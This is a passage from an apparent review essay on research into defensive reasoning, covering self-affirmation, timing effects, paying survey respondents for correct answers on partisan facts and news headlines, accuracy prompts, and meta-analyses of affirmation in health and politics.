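People could accept a warning because they have considered it properly or because they have stopped paying attention to its flaws. Several experiments have therefore examined what affirmed people notice.

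Van Koningsbruggen and colleagues, in *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009), had 84 coffee drinkers and non-drinkers read about the dangers of caffeine after a self-affirmation or control task. Participants then judged as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words (a lexical decision task). People recognise a word faster when related ideas are already on their mind. Among coffee drinkers, affirmation made threat-related thoughts more accessible. Affirmed coffee drinkers also judged the message to be of higher quality and were more inclined to take precautions.

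Klein and Harris, in *Self-Affirmation Enhances Attentional Bias Toward Threatening Components of a Persuasive Message*, had women who drank alcohol read an article linking alcohol to breast cancer, and then measured their attention to words on a screen. Moderately heavy drinkers directed their attention towards the article's threatening words if they had affirmed a value, and away from them if they had not. This pattern did not appear for threatening words that were not in the article, so affirmation did not simply make the women more alert to danger in general. The heaviest drinkers showed neither pattern, which is an important limit on the result because they may have had the most to gain from the warning.

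Affirmation also seems to affect how people respond to their own mistakes. In *Preserving Integrity in the Face of Performance Threat*, Legault and colleagues recorded participants' electrical brain activity during a task. Affirmed participants performed better than the others and, when they made errors, showed a stronger error-related negativity, a signal associated with monitoring one's mistakes.

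Together, these results count against the idea that affirmed people accept bad news because they have stopped noticing it. But people can pay close attention and still judge unfairly, as the readers in Sherman and Kunda's 1989 experiment did. A strong response to an error on a laboratory task also does not show that the person would accept a correction from someone else.

### Affirming before a defensive conclusion

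In the caffeine and abortion experiments, participants did the affirmation after reading the threatening material, and it still worked. Sherman and colleagues took this to mean that the order mattered little, because people keep reinterpreting what they have read before and even after someone asks for their opinion.

*When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (Critcher, Dunning and Armor, 2010) reports four experiments on the timing of self-affirmation. Affirmation before threatening feedback made people less defensive. Affirmation after the feedback reduced defensiveness only if people had not yet reached a defensive conclusion.

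The researchers suggest that people do not always defend themselves spontaneously, and that the experimenter's questions may prompt them to do it. For example, a student who gets a bad score may feel hurt but not decide that the test was unfair until she is asked on a questionnaire how fair it was. If this is right, the affirmation in the caffeine and abortion experiments still came before the prompt to be defensive, because participants had read the material but had not yet answered any questions about it.

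Similarly, accountability made people more self-critical only if they learned of it before they had formed or expressed a view. These two findings make timing fairly difficult in practice. P23 rejected the chatbot's correction about overfitting while working and rated its reliability only later, so a self-affirmation exercise just before the rating would probably have come too late.

### Mood, distraction and self-esteem

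The effects of self-affirmation do not seem to come from improved mood, though writing about friends or a favourite hobby might cheer people up, and cheerful people may be less critical of what they read. In the caffeine experiment, affirmed women reported feeling better about themselves than the others did (6.94 against 6.07 on a nine-point scale), but their mood was no better (5.84 against 6.10). Affirmation also had no significant effect on mood in the abortion experiment. Nor does a good mood easily explain why affirmed students gave lower ratings to an advocate they agreed with, or thought themselves at greater risk of HIV.

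Cohen and colleagues (2000) also reported that people with higher self-regard were less biased in rating the two advocates (a correlation of −.31), whereas mood was only weakly related to bias (−.12). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because with 64 people two correlations can easily differ by that much by chance, and the researchers had not randomly assigned self-regard. They conceded that a good mood might still be necessary for affirmation to work, even if it was not enough. Sherman (2013), in *Self-Affirmation*, describes a more direct test in which researchers tried to improve some participants' mood. After a tiring task, affirmation helped people persist at another tedious one, but the mood treatment did not. However, that experiment measured persistence, not openness to unwelcome information.

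Distraction is a less likely explanation. In the experiment on foreign policy, affirmed students said they had read the report as carefully as the others, and they listed about as many thoughts about it. They also did not decide that the subject was unimportant. When they had their convictions in mind, affirmed students rated problems in the Middle East as more important than students who had recalled a failure did (7.22 against 5.87), and their thoughts about the report were less negative.

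Higher self-esteem, in the sense of a generally high opinion of oneself, cannot be the whole explanation either. Cohen and colleagues point to older studies in which people with high self-esteem resisted persuasion more than others, presumably because they trusted their own beliefs. In other research, people with high self-esteem were as defensive as anyone else unless something first reminded them of their strengths. This suggests that having other sources of worth in mind at the right moment matters more than high self-esteem itself. However, the older persuasion studies mostly used weak messages on subjects people cared little about, so their results may have little bearing on how people with high self-esteem handle real threats.

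Critcher and Dunning developed this idea in *Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat* (2015). A threat makes people think of themselves mainly in terms of the threatened part, and affirmation brings the other parts back into view. Affirmed and unaffirmed participants rated the threatened part equally important, but affirmed participants rated it less "all-defining". Crocker, Niiya and Mischkowski (2008), in *Why Does Writing About Important Values Reduce Defensiveness?*, put more emphasis on positive feelings towards other people. Many participants write about friends and family, so an essay could easily broaden their perspective and produce these feelings at once. Sherman acknowledged in 2013 that many psychologists still considered the cause unresolved.

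### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

Self-affirmation, like accountability, could make people take both good and bad arguments more seriously, so researchers have to vary the quality of the arguments to find out whether it improves judgment.

*Motivated Resistance to Counterattitudinal Arguments* (Correll, 2000) tested self-affirmation with arguments about raising tuition fees. *The Effect of Self-Affirmation in Nonthreatening Persuasion Domains* (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, 2007) describes the version published in 2004. Students opposed to an increase watched two speakers debate it and rated each argument as they heard it. Each speaker used strong, moderate and weak arguments. Unaffirmed students did not distinguish strong opposing arguments from weak ones, but affirmed students rated the strong ones more highly. This is some of the best evidence that affirmation can improve judgment,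 because a general willingness to agree would have raised the ratings of weak arguments too. However, affirmation reduced bias only among students who considered the issue important.

Affirmation tended to make students who cared little about tuition less sensitive to the quality of the arguments, though not significantly. Briñol and colleagues examined whether affirmation has this effect by using an advertisement for a mobile phone, a topic unlikely to threaten anyone. The strong arguments were that the phone was waterproof and shock-resistant and used little battery power; the weak ones were that it had a clock and a two-digit password.

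In the first experiment, 111 students in Madrid wrote about values before reading one of the advertisements. Unaffirmed students rated the phone 7.4 on a nine-point scale after the strong version and 4.3 after the weak one. Affirmed students rated it 6.6 and 4.8, so the quality of the arguments made less difference to them. The drop for the strong version was significant on its own, but the rise for the weak version was not. The experiment gives better evidence that affirmation made students harder to persuade with strong arguments than that it made them easier to persuade with weak ones.

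When 73 other students wrote about values after reading, the effect reversed. The difference between the strong and weak versions was 1.5 points without affirmation (5.3 against 3.8) and 2.5 points with it (5.6 against 3.1). A third experiment, which used only the strong advertisement, directly compared writing before reading with writing after reading and found a similar reversal.

Briñol and colleagues attribute both effects to confidence, which affirmation increased in a fourth experiment. People who feel confident before reading a message see less need to study it, while those who become confident afterwards rely more on the thoughts they have just had. This helps if those thoughts were sensible, as they presumably were about a phone with a two-digit password. But if someone has already thought of poor excuses for rejecting a correction, added confidence could make those excuses more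 convincing to them. Briñol and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it would fit the finding that affirmation fails once people have reached a defensive conclusion.

Defenders of self-affirmation accept these results but dispute how far they apply. *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (2009) describes both the less careful reading and the harder bargaining as effects the theory predicts under particular conditions. Sherman argues that affirmation probably works differently in people who are not under threat. He cites a 2011 study by Klein and colleagues in which affirmed people became more open to strong health messages but not weak ones. In another 2011 study, by Griffin and Harris, affirmation helped people at high risk learn from a warning without unduly alarming those at low risk.

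This reply is reasonable and fits Correll's finding that affirmation reduced bias only among students who cared about the issue. It also means that anyone using the exercise has to know in advance who will feel threatened, because the same correction may embarrass one reader and only inform another. The exercise could make the first reader fairer but the second less attentive.

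## Survey experiments that pay people for correct answers

Accuracy incentives require less of people than accountability or self-affirmation, because people only have to want the money. Most of the evidence comes from political surveys in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2010 poll in which 45% of Republicans said Barack Obama was born abroad, compared with 8% of Democrats.

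Some of those Republicans presumably believed what they said, but others may not have. As the political scientist Erik Peterson points out in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), people lose nothing in an ordinary survey by giving a false answer that reflects well on their party. A review of the evidence, *Expressive survey responding*, describes two ways people might give such answers insincerely. They may be cheerleading, as political scientists often call expressive responding, or they may not know the answer and give the one they most enjoy. Paying for correct answers means that cheerleaders give up money, but it gives people who don't know the answer much less reason to change.

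### What a payment can change

Suppose someone has to choose between a congenial answer, which makes their side look good, and an uncongenial one. They think the congenial answer is true with probability p, they earn b for a correct answer, and supporting their side is worth e to them. On average, the congenial answer is then worth pb + e and the uncongenial one (1 − p)b, so they give the congenial answer when

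e > (1 − 2p)b.

Suppose a person thinks the congenial answer has probability p of being correct, and giving it is worth e dollars to them whether or not it is correct. If p is 0.3 and e is $0.20, any payment above $0.50 for a correct answer makes them switch to the other answer. If p is 0.45, the payment must exceed $2.00. At 0.5 no payment is enough, because both answers are equally likely to win the money and the person enjoys giving only the congenial one. If p is 0.6, the person believes the congenial answer, and the payment is another reason to give it.

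Payment should therefore work best on people who are fairly sure that the truth is unwelcome. This is a simplified version of the model that Bullock and colleagues use, which also assumes that people place some value on honesty. That value works like a small, constant payment and explains why many people give unwelcome answers without being paid.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a payment may also make people think harder and change their beliefs. Someone who first thinks the congenial answer 60% likely might think for another half a minute, remember a news report, and lower the figure to 30%. If the person had thought 30% all along, the payment would only have stopped them from giving the congenial answer to support their side. The experimenter sees the same switch from one answer to the other in both cases.

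Payment can also make answers less sincere, because it rewards agreement with the experimenter's answer key. Someone who is 80% sure that a story is true, but expects fact-checkers to call it false, has an incentive to answer "false."

### Facts that embarrass one party

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked 419 Democrats and Republicans questions such as whether casualties in Iraq had risen or fallen over the past year. Participants had 20 seconds for each question, which left little time to look anything up. For about half of them, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers valued each entry at about 17 cents. On a scale from 0 (the most Republican answer) to 1 (the most Democratic), the average gap between the parties was 0.118 without the prize draw and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%.

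A second experiment, in 2012, offered between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The gap between the parties fell by 60%, from 0.145 to 0.058. Some participants could also earn between 20% and 33% of the prize by saying that they did not know. Among them the gap was 0.028, 80% smaller than without payment. On the question of how unemployment had changed under George W. Bush, these three gaps correspond to differences of about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

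Participants who were offered $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know" chose "don't know" 48% of the time. They answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a random guess had roughly a 20% chance of being right and earned about 20 cents on average. A person who could only guess should therefore choose "don't know" unless cheering for their party was worth more than about 13 cents to them. Some participants may have preferred a certain payment to a gamble, but the 48% figure still suggests that many people who give partisan answers know that they are guessing.

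The further fall in the gap overstates how much more the two parties agreed, because Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" on a question the same score, whichever party the person supported, and so counted it as agreement. If 48% of the people on each side had chosen that option at random, the gap would have fallen from 0.058 to 0.030, which is almost exactly what happened. The people who did give an answer were apparently about as divided as those paid only for correct answers.

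It is also unclear whether larger payments work better, as the model predicts. The gap was 56% smaller with a payment of 10 cents and 80% smaller with $1, but the difference between these two effects was only marginally significant, and 75 cents seemed to reduce the gap less than 10 cents did.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found that money may not be necessary to reduce partisan bias. They surveyed American adults in 2004 and 2008 about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the person's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 points when each correct answer earned $1 or $2. In 2008, another group instead read an appeal that explained that the questions had right and wrong answers, asked people to be as accurate as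 they could, and promised to show them their score. Bias in that survey was 3.8 points with money, 3.4 with the appeal and 9.9 with neither.

But the appeal did not make people more accurate. The share of correct answers was 33.2% without it and 33.5% with it. Errors that favoured the person's own party fell from 38.3% to 34.9%, and errors against it rose from 28.4% to 31.6%. People made about as many mistakes as before, but spread them more evenly. Someone who wants to be fair but does not know the answer may not be able to do better. So a fall in partisan bias is not in itself evidence that people have become more accurate.

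The effects appeared only among people who knew a good deal about politics. This fits the model, since they were the most likely to know the unwelcome answer. Payment and the appeal worked about half as well when the questions mentioned President Bush by name, which presumably made supporting one's side more satisfying, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Reading unwelcome data

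These surveys tested what people remembered or could guess, not how they treated information in front of them. *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2017) came closer to testing the latter. Participants read about an invented study comparing cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. A reader who notices only the 223 will conclude that bans go with rising crime. But crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and only 16% of the others, so the cities with a ban did better. The other version swapped the labels "increase" and "decrease", which reversed the conclusion.

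Participants then had to report which result the data supported, whether or not they believed the study. After the table was off the screen, half of them learned that the correct answer would earn them an extra 10 cents. They could no longer read the data more carefully, so the payment could affect only how they thought back to the table and what they chose to report. A second task used a similar table about raising the minimum wage. The table below shows the percentage of people who answered correctly.

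| Participants | Unwelcome result, no payment | Welcome result, no payment | Unwelcome result, payment | Welcome result, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of concealed carry | 42.6 | 54.6 | 40.1 | 54.0 |
| Opponents of concealed carry | 41.0 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 53.1 |
| Opponents of a higher minimum wage | 62.0 | 89.3 | 70.4 | 86.7 |
| Supporters of a higher minimum wage | 87.0 | 76.2 | 86.3 | 79.6 |

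Without payment, both sides of the handgun debate were less likely to report an unwelcome result correctly than a welcome one. Paying ten cents for a correct answer removed this bias among opponents of concealed carry but had no effect on supporters. A later handgun study with a broader sample, which used only unwelcome results, again found no effect on supporters. Opponents improved less than in the first study, with correct answers rising from 25.6% to 32.5%, a borderline effect. Payment also reduced bias among opponents of a higher minimum wage, though not significantly. Supporters of a higher minimum wage did better with the unwelcome result than with the welcome one, which neither cheerleading nor defensive reading explains.

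Khanna and Sood also asked people how convincing and well executed the handgun study was, without paying for these ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, people offered no payment earlier rated the study 0.08 points higher when its result was welcome. Among those given a chance to earn 10 cents, the difference was 0.42. Khanna and Sood call this the "whack-a-mole nature" of bias, meaning that people who can no longer deny what a study found may find fault with the study instead.

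Paying people to report a result correctly does not seem to have made them any fairer in judging the method behind it. Payment may even have moved defensive judgment from one question to the other instead of reducing it, but the evidence for this is weak. The bias in ratings was statistically significant only with payment, but judging by the reported statistics, a difference of this size between the paid and unpaid groups could fairly often arise by chance.

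The bias also appears on topics other than handguns. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, used a similar table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases. Among 1,016 people who were not offered payment for reading it correctly, accuracy rose by four to five percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how well the data suited their politics. Chung and colleagues note that Khanna and Sood's offer, made after people had seen the data, tests whether payment changes what people report, and that testing whether it changes what they learn requires making the offer beforehand.

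More effort might not help every reader, however. Chung and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Kahan and others in which people who were good with numbers were the most biased in reading unwelcome data, apparently because they used their skill to check it more closely than welcome data. In other research, people who knew more about science were more willing to accept data from the opposing party. If Kahan's result is right, an incentive has to make people check welcome data as closely as unwelcome data, not just work harder overall.

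### True and false headlines

The strongest evidence that payment can make people more accurate about unwelcome information comes from four experiments with 3,364 Americans, which began in November 2020. Participants judged the accuracy of news headlines. Half the headlines were true, and half of each kind, true and false, appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans. One true headline, from the Associated Press, reported that Facebook had removed Trump advertisements containing symbols the Nazis once used. A false one claimed that the White House chef had quit because Trump ate only fast food.

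In the first experiment, half of the 462 participants could earn 50 cents by judging at least 13 of the 16 headlines correctly, or $1 for at least 15. Those offered payment got an average of 11.01 right, compared with 10.43 for the rest. The researchers measured partisan bias as the number of headlines favouring their own party that people called true, minus the number favouring the other party that they called true. Offering payment reduced this bias from 1.91 to 1.31 (31%). Most of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. People accepted 52% of these when offered payment and 38% when not.

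The second experiment, with 998 participants, also paid some people for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. People scored as follows when they then judged the headlines' accuracy:

| What earned money | Correct judgments out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.02 |
| Accuracy | 11.01 |
| Predicting what one's party would like | 9.78 |
| Both | 10.42 |

Paying people to think about what their party would like lowered accuracy overall, although the small drop from 10.02 to 9.78 was not significant by itself. It also made people more willing to share stories that suited their side, whether true or false. Paying for both accuracy and party appeal removed most of the benefit of the accuracy payment. This matters outside the laboratory, where people who want to be accurate usually want other rewards too, such as the approval of friends.

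The third experiment had 921 participants, matched to the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Payment again improved accuracy and reduced bias. The researchers suspected that people were reacting to the names of news outlets, so they removed the names for some participants. The effects looked smaller without them, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

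The fourth experiment, with 983 participants, compared payment with a message. The message said that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories harms one's reputation, asked participants to be accurate, and promised feedback on how well they had done. Participants accepted 35% of the true headlines that favoured the other party with neither payment nor the message, 44% with the message and 49% with payment. But across all the headlines, the message did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce partisan bias, whereas payment did both.

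In the combined data from the four experiments, payment increased belief in all eight true headlines but did not reduce belief in any of the false ones. So it made people less defensive about unwelcome truths without making them any better at rejecting false headlines that suited their side.

Conservatives were less accurate than liberals in these experiments, but payment improved their accuracy more, from 9.26 correct judgments to 10.12. Unpaid liberals averaged 10.93. Some of the gap between the groups therefore came from how much they cared about being right on this task rather than what they knew.

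### When payment has little effect

In July 2020, Peterson and Shanto Iyengar tested whether payment would reduce disagreement about COVID-19 (Peterson and Iyengar 2022, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*). A total of 1,447 Democrats and Republicans answered five questions on topics such as the origin of the virus and whether scientists agreed that hydroxychloroquine could treat it. Before each question, they chose one of five news articles to read, from sources that included a left-leaning outlet, a right-leaning outlet and a health expert.

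Offering 25 cents for each correct answer raised accuracy by one percentage point, which was not significant, and offering $1 raised it by three. The gap between the parties shrank by about 10%, which was also not significant. On other political topics, such as immigrant crime and climate change, the gap was 32 points without payment and shrank by 9 points with 25 cents and 6 points with $1. This effect is clear but much smaller than the one Bullock and colleagues found with similar sums.

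Payment barely changed which articles people chose to read. Some of the partisan articles left out the fact that people needed, so anyone who distrusted their usual source had a reason to try another. People therefore seem to have sincerely expected their preferred outlets to be right. They were also confident, choosing one of the top two levels of certainty for 59% of their wrong answers on COVID-19. In the model's terms, p was well above 0.5 for them, so there was no reason to expect money to help.

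Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated*, tested much larger sums. They asked 3,206 people to rate the accuracy of nonpolitical headlines, such as a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet, on a seven-point scale. Participants then saw a rating from either a Trump voter or a Biden voter and could revise their own. The researchers had picked advisers whose ratings matched the average of three professional fact-checkers, so the advice was always good. Some participants could earn up to one cent for their revised rating, while others could earn up to $10, losing $2 if they were one point off and $8 if they were two points off.

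Democrats followed the advice less when it came from a Republican, while Republicans treated both kinds of adviser alike. If Democrats had merely disliked agreeing with a Trump voter, the chance to earn $10 should have made them more willing to do so. But contrary to what Zhang and Rand had expected, Democrats discounted Republican advice just as much when they could earn $10 as when they could earn one cent.

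The Democrats appear to have believed that Republicans were worse at the task, although the two groups were about equally accurate. When asked, they said Republicans were worse, and a $10 reward for a correct answer did not change their response. But when people learned that members of the other party had done better in 17 out of 20 comparisons, their estimate of the chance that their own party was better fell by about 19 percentage points. The researchers did not test whether people then followed advice from the other party more readily.

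Zhang and Rand acknowledge that even $10 might be too little. But on some measures people followed advice somewhat more at the higher stakes, so the money had some effect, though it did not make them any fairer to the other side. Evidence about competence is a more promising remedy than a bonus for someone who is mistaken about who is competent.

### Reminders without payment

Accuracy prompts are cheaper than payments. They typically ask people to consider whether a headline is accurate before deciding what to share online. Studies usually measure sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones. Across 20 experiments with 26,863 participants, prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%.

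Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work for Republicans designed a joint analysis. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel and colleagues (2024) combined 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 different ways, so that the result would not depend on one team's choice of method. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 analyses. But the effect of prompts that ask people to evaluate a single headline differed significantly by party.

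The two camps still disagree about how much this matters. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, says in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (2024) that it is "pretty ambiguous" whether the effect is smaller for Republicans, and that any difference would be hard to detect. Researchers have also tested prompts outside the laboratory. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes trials of advertisements that reminded people about accuracy, with 33 million users on Facebook and about 76,000 on Twitter.

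This research has limited bearing on defensive judgment. People may decide not to share a story because they stopped to ask whether it is true, without changing their opinion of it. The prompts also work mainly by making people less willing to spread falsehoods, whereas payment mainly made them more willing to accept unwelcome truths.

### Does payment change beliefs or only answers?

Bullock and colleagues take their results as evidence that partisans disagree less about facts than surveys suggest. Peterson and Iyengar reply that the disagreement is real, at least on COVID-19. The questions they asked may explain the difference. Bullock and colleagues asked about economic trends and casualty figures that few people follow closely, and when people were also paid for choosing "don't know," they chose it nearly half the time. Peterson and Iyengar asked about a pandemic that people had been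 arguing about for months, and even those who were wrong felt sure. In the model, payment should reduce partisan disagreement only when people privately doubt the answer that suits their party.

But neither result settles how much people's wishes affect their beliefs. People whose answers change when they are paid were not necessarily lying before. Prior and colleagues suggest that people who want to be consistent with their party stop searching their memory as soon as they find something they like, while people who want to be accurate keep searching. Payment would then change what people honestly conclude. The headline experiments offer some support for this, since people who could earn money spent slightly longer on each headline.

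A belief can be biased even if payment fails to shift it. Kunda argued that people do not notice when their wishes influence their reasoning. Democrats may have come to think badly of Republicans' judgment partly because they enjoyed thinking so, and believed it sincerely by the time Zhang and Rand offered them $10. Zhang and Rand accept that wishes may have helped form the belief. Paying people when they answer cannot undo years of selective reading, so these experiments can detect insincere answers but cannot rule out that sincere answers are defensive.

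Participants may also just give the answer they think will be marked correct, whether or not they believe it. The researchers who ran the headline experiments consider this unlikely to explain the whole effect, because few participants admitted to answering against their beliefs, and because the unpaid message also increased belief in unwelcome true headlines. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because the message promised people feedback on their accuracy, so anyone who wanted a good score still had a reason to guess what the fact-checkers thought.

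The size of the payments counts against a purely financial explanation. Participants in the headline experiments had to get 13 of 16 right to earn anything, and the average was about 11, so many had little chance of a bonus. In the survey by Prior and colleagues, a polite request worked as well as paying $2 an answer. Offering money may work partly by telling people that a question has a right answer and that someone will check it. If so, part of the effect is closer to that of accountability than to that of a financial reward.

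So far, payment has changed the answers it rewards much more clearly than it has changed anything else. The best test would be whether people still judge more fairly without the money, but there is little evidence on that. In the headline experiments, participants also said which stories they would share, and they weren't paid for those answers. When the researchers combined all four experiments, those paid for accuracy were more discerning in what they chose to share, but the effect was very small and only the first experiment showed it on its own. Khanna and Sood's participants were no fairer in their unpaid ratings of the study.

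In *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization*, Stagnaro (2025) paid participants for learning facts about gun control, then tested whether this knowledge affected their attitudes. Stagnaro concluded that it can bring opposing attitudes closer together. Paying people to learn avoids some of the doubt about whether paid answers are sincere, because researchers can measure attitudes without rewarding any particular one.

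All these payments required someone to know the right answer, as is the case when annotators are paid based on gold questions, whose answers are already known. When nobody knows the answer, a payer can only reward people for agreeing with someone's opinion. The second headline experiment suggests that this could do harm, because people who were paid for correctly predicting which headlines their party would like became worse at judging which were true.

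## Replications and meta-analyses of accountability and self-affirmation

Many experiments on accountability and self-affirmation had fewer than 100 participants. With so few people, chance can make an effect look much larger or smaller than it is, and usually only large estimates reach statistical significance. Journals have mostly published significant results, so the published estimates are too high on average.

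Larger replications can correct this if researchers publish them regardless of the results. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the bigger ones, so it is more precise than a single experiment. But its average will still be too high if researchers never published the unsuccessful studies.

### Self-affirmation and health messages

The evidence for self-affirmation is strongest on health. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) combines 144 experimental tests, with the following results:

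| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Average effect, in standard deviations | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behavior | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

An effect of 0.17 means that the average affirmed person accepted the message more readily than roughly 57% of unaffirmed people did. If affirmation had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

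The early experiment on caffeine warnings suggested a much larger effect. Affirmed coffee drinkers scored 3.08 points higher on acceptance than unaffirmed ones. The standard deviation on such a scale can't be much more than four points, so the effect was at least about 0.77 standard deviations, over four times the later average. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the early figure covers only people whom the warning threatened, while some of the later tests may have included people with little to fear.

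The tests of acceptance averaged about 100 participants. In an experiment of that size, the two groups must differ by about 0.39 standard deviations for the result to be significant, which is more than twice the average effect of 0.17. If the true effect were always 0.17, only about one in seven such experiments would find a significant effect, and all of those would overestimate it. One nonsignificant result from an experiment of this size is therefore weak evidence that affirmation does nothing.

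Affirmation changed behavior more than it changed acceptance or intentions, which is odd because people are supposed to change their behavior as a result of accepting the message. One possible explanation is that the tests of behavior were the smallest, with about 59 participants each, and so were the most likely to overestimate the effect. Another is that affirmation helps people carry out a change for reasons unrelated to how they read the warning. In one experiment that Sherman describes, for instance, it helped people persist at a tedious task. The figure for acceptance is therefore a better guide to defensive judgment than the figure for behavior.

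*The impact of self-affirmation on defensive processing of health messages* (He, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 55 published studies with 10,611 participants. On average, affirmation slightly increased how effective people found the message, how much at risk they felt, and how far they believed that the recommended action would work. It also had a small effect on behavior. Affirmation worked best among people for whom the message had little personal relevance, which is nearly the opposite of the theory's prediction that it should mainly help people who feel threatened. The two most common exercises, in which people affirm their values or their desirable traits, were not effective when the message was highly relevant to people.

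This counts against the theory, but not decisively. Threat was not randomly assigned across studies, and studies of heavy smokers, for example, may also differ from other studies in their messages and methods. In the caffeine experiment, where everyone read the same article, affirmation helped the coffee drinkers but not the others. However, He's result fits Klein and Harris's study, in which affirmation had no clear effect on the heaviest drinkers' attention. A few minutes of writing may be too little to help the most threatened people.

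He also found that affirmation reduced the negative emotions that health warnings aroused. He found very little evidence that emotions explained affirmation's other effects, which agrees with the laboratory evidence on mood.

Results from schools and universities look similar. *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings*, another meta-analysis, reports a small average benefit for academic performance and well-being, but notes that some recent studies found little or no effect.

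### Self-affirmation and politics

In March 2018, the communication researcher Benjamin Lyons asked other researchers for unpublished studies of self-affirmation and political behavior, whatever the results. He included every study they offered. Eight teams contributed 11 experiments, and three of the teams published theirs during the project.

The teams used different exercises and measured different outcomes, including belief in conspiracy theories, dislike of the other party, opinions of news sources and factual beliefs. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* reports that affirmation had no overall effect in any of the studies. The researchers then checked whether it had worked among the people it should have helped, such as strong partisans. They converted every outcome to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much more affirmation changed these people's answers than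 everyone else's. The average difference was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. For the unpublished studies alone, it was 0.01 (−0.004 to 0.020).

The average is hard to interpret because it combines such different outcomes, and the researchers urge caution about it. One experiment had 3,799 participants, but some of the others were too small to show reliably whether affirmation works better for one group than another. Lyons collected the studies by asking for unpublished work. Researchers who had found that affirmation worked had probably published already, so the request was likely to bring in mostly failures. This may make the average too low, much as selective publication makes averages of published studies too high.

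Five of the eight teams also gave participants no new information, and only asked about their political opinions after the exercise. Affirmation might still help there by making people more willing to consider unwelcome facts they already know. Only the other three teams tested how people treat new information, by showing them a message or a correction, and their results were no more encouraging.

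Earlier studies had reported that affirmation reduces political bias, but most were small, and the conditions under which it worked varied between studies. Hardly anyone had tried to reproduce those conditions. In a 2013 study by van Prooijen, Sparks and Jessop, affirmation gave people with a positive ecological outlook more constructive motives for protecting the environment but made the motives of people with a negative outlook less constructive. John Kotcher, who contributed one of the 11 experiments, has suggested that affirmation can set off helpful and harmful processes at the same time. The added confidence that Briñol and colleagues observed could both help and harm.

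### Correcting political misperceptions

Three of the 11 experiments, reported in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2017), tested affirmation both with and without a correction. Some participants did the usual affirmation writing exercise and others did a control task. Separately, the researchers showed some participants a graph of the correct information.

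In the first experiment, in October 2008, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how the number of insurgent attacks in Iraq had changed after the United States sent more troops in 2007. Attacks had fallen sharply, which was inconvenient for people who wanted the troops to withdraw. An estimated 56% of these people answered wrongly with neither the affirmation exercise nor the graph, compared with 40% with affirmation alone, 33% with the graph alone, and 38% with both. So affirmation seemed to help people who received no correction, but it did not make the correction work better.

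The second experiment, in February 2011, was about the number of jobs, which had risen by about a million over the previous year. Affirmation did not have the expected effect on people who disapproved of President Obama's handling of the economy. The researchers then divided these people by whether they considered the economy the country's most important issue, because Correll had found that affirmation worked only for people who cared about the subject. Among those who considered it most important and had not seen the graph, affirmation reduced wrong answers from 93% to 69% and increased the time taken to answer by about five seconds. When people had seen the graph, affirmation again made almost no difference.

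The third experiment tested beliefs about global temperatures among Republicans and found a different pattern. Affirmation alone had no significant effect on strong Republicans. But 33% of those who did the affirmation exercise and saw the graph called global warming just a theory, compared with 48% of those who only saw the graph. Affirmation seemed to help other Republicans when they received no information. In that condition, 45% of those who did the exercise called global warming just a theory, compared with 65% of those who did not, though this difference was only marginally significant.

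Each result has a plausible explanation, but the explanation is different each time. The researchers also defined the threatened group differently in each experiment, and the groups became very small. The jobs experiment had 471 people in its main analysis, and dividing them by condition, approval of Obama and the importance of the economy produces 24 groups of about 20 people on average. With groups this small, some striking differences will appear by chance.

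If affirmation really does help people who receive no correction, this suggests that some of them already suspected the unwelcome answer and found it easier to admit after affirming a value. Payment had a similar effect in surveys about politics. But this would not show that affirmation makes people fairer to new evidence. The graph worked much more reliably than affirmation. Even without affirmation, it reduced the share of strong Republicans who wrongly said that temperatures had fallen or stayed the same from 35% to 12%, and the share of other Republicans from 49% to 10%. A paragraph with similar information had no significant effect.

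### Why the results for health and politics differ

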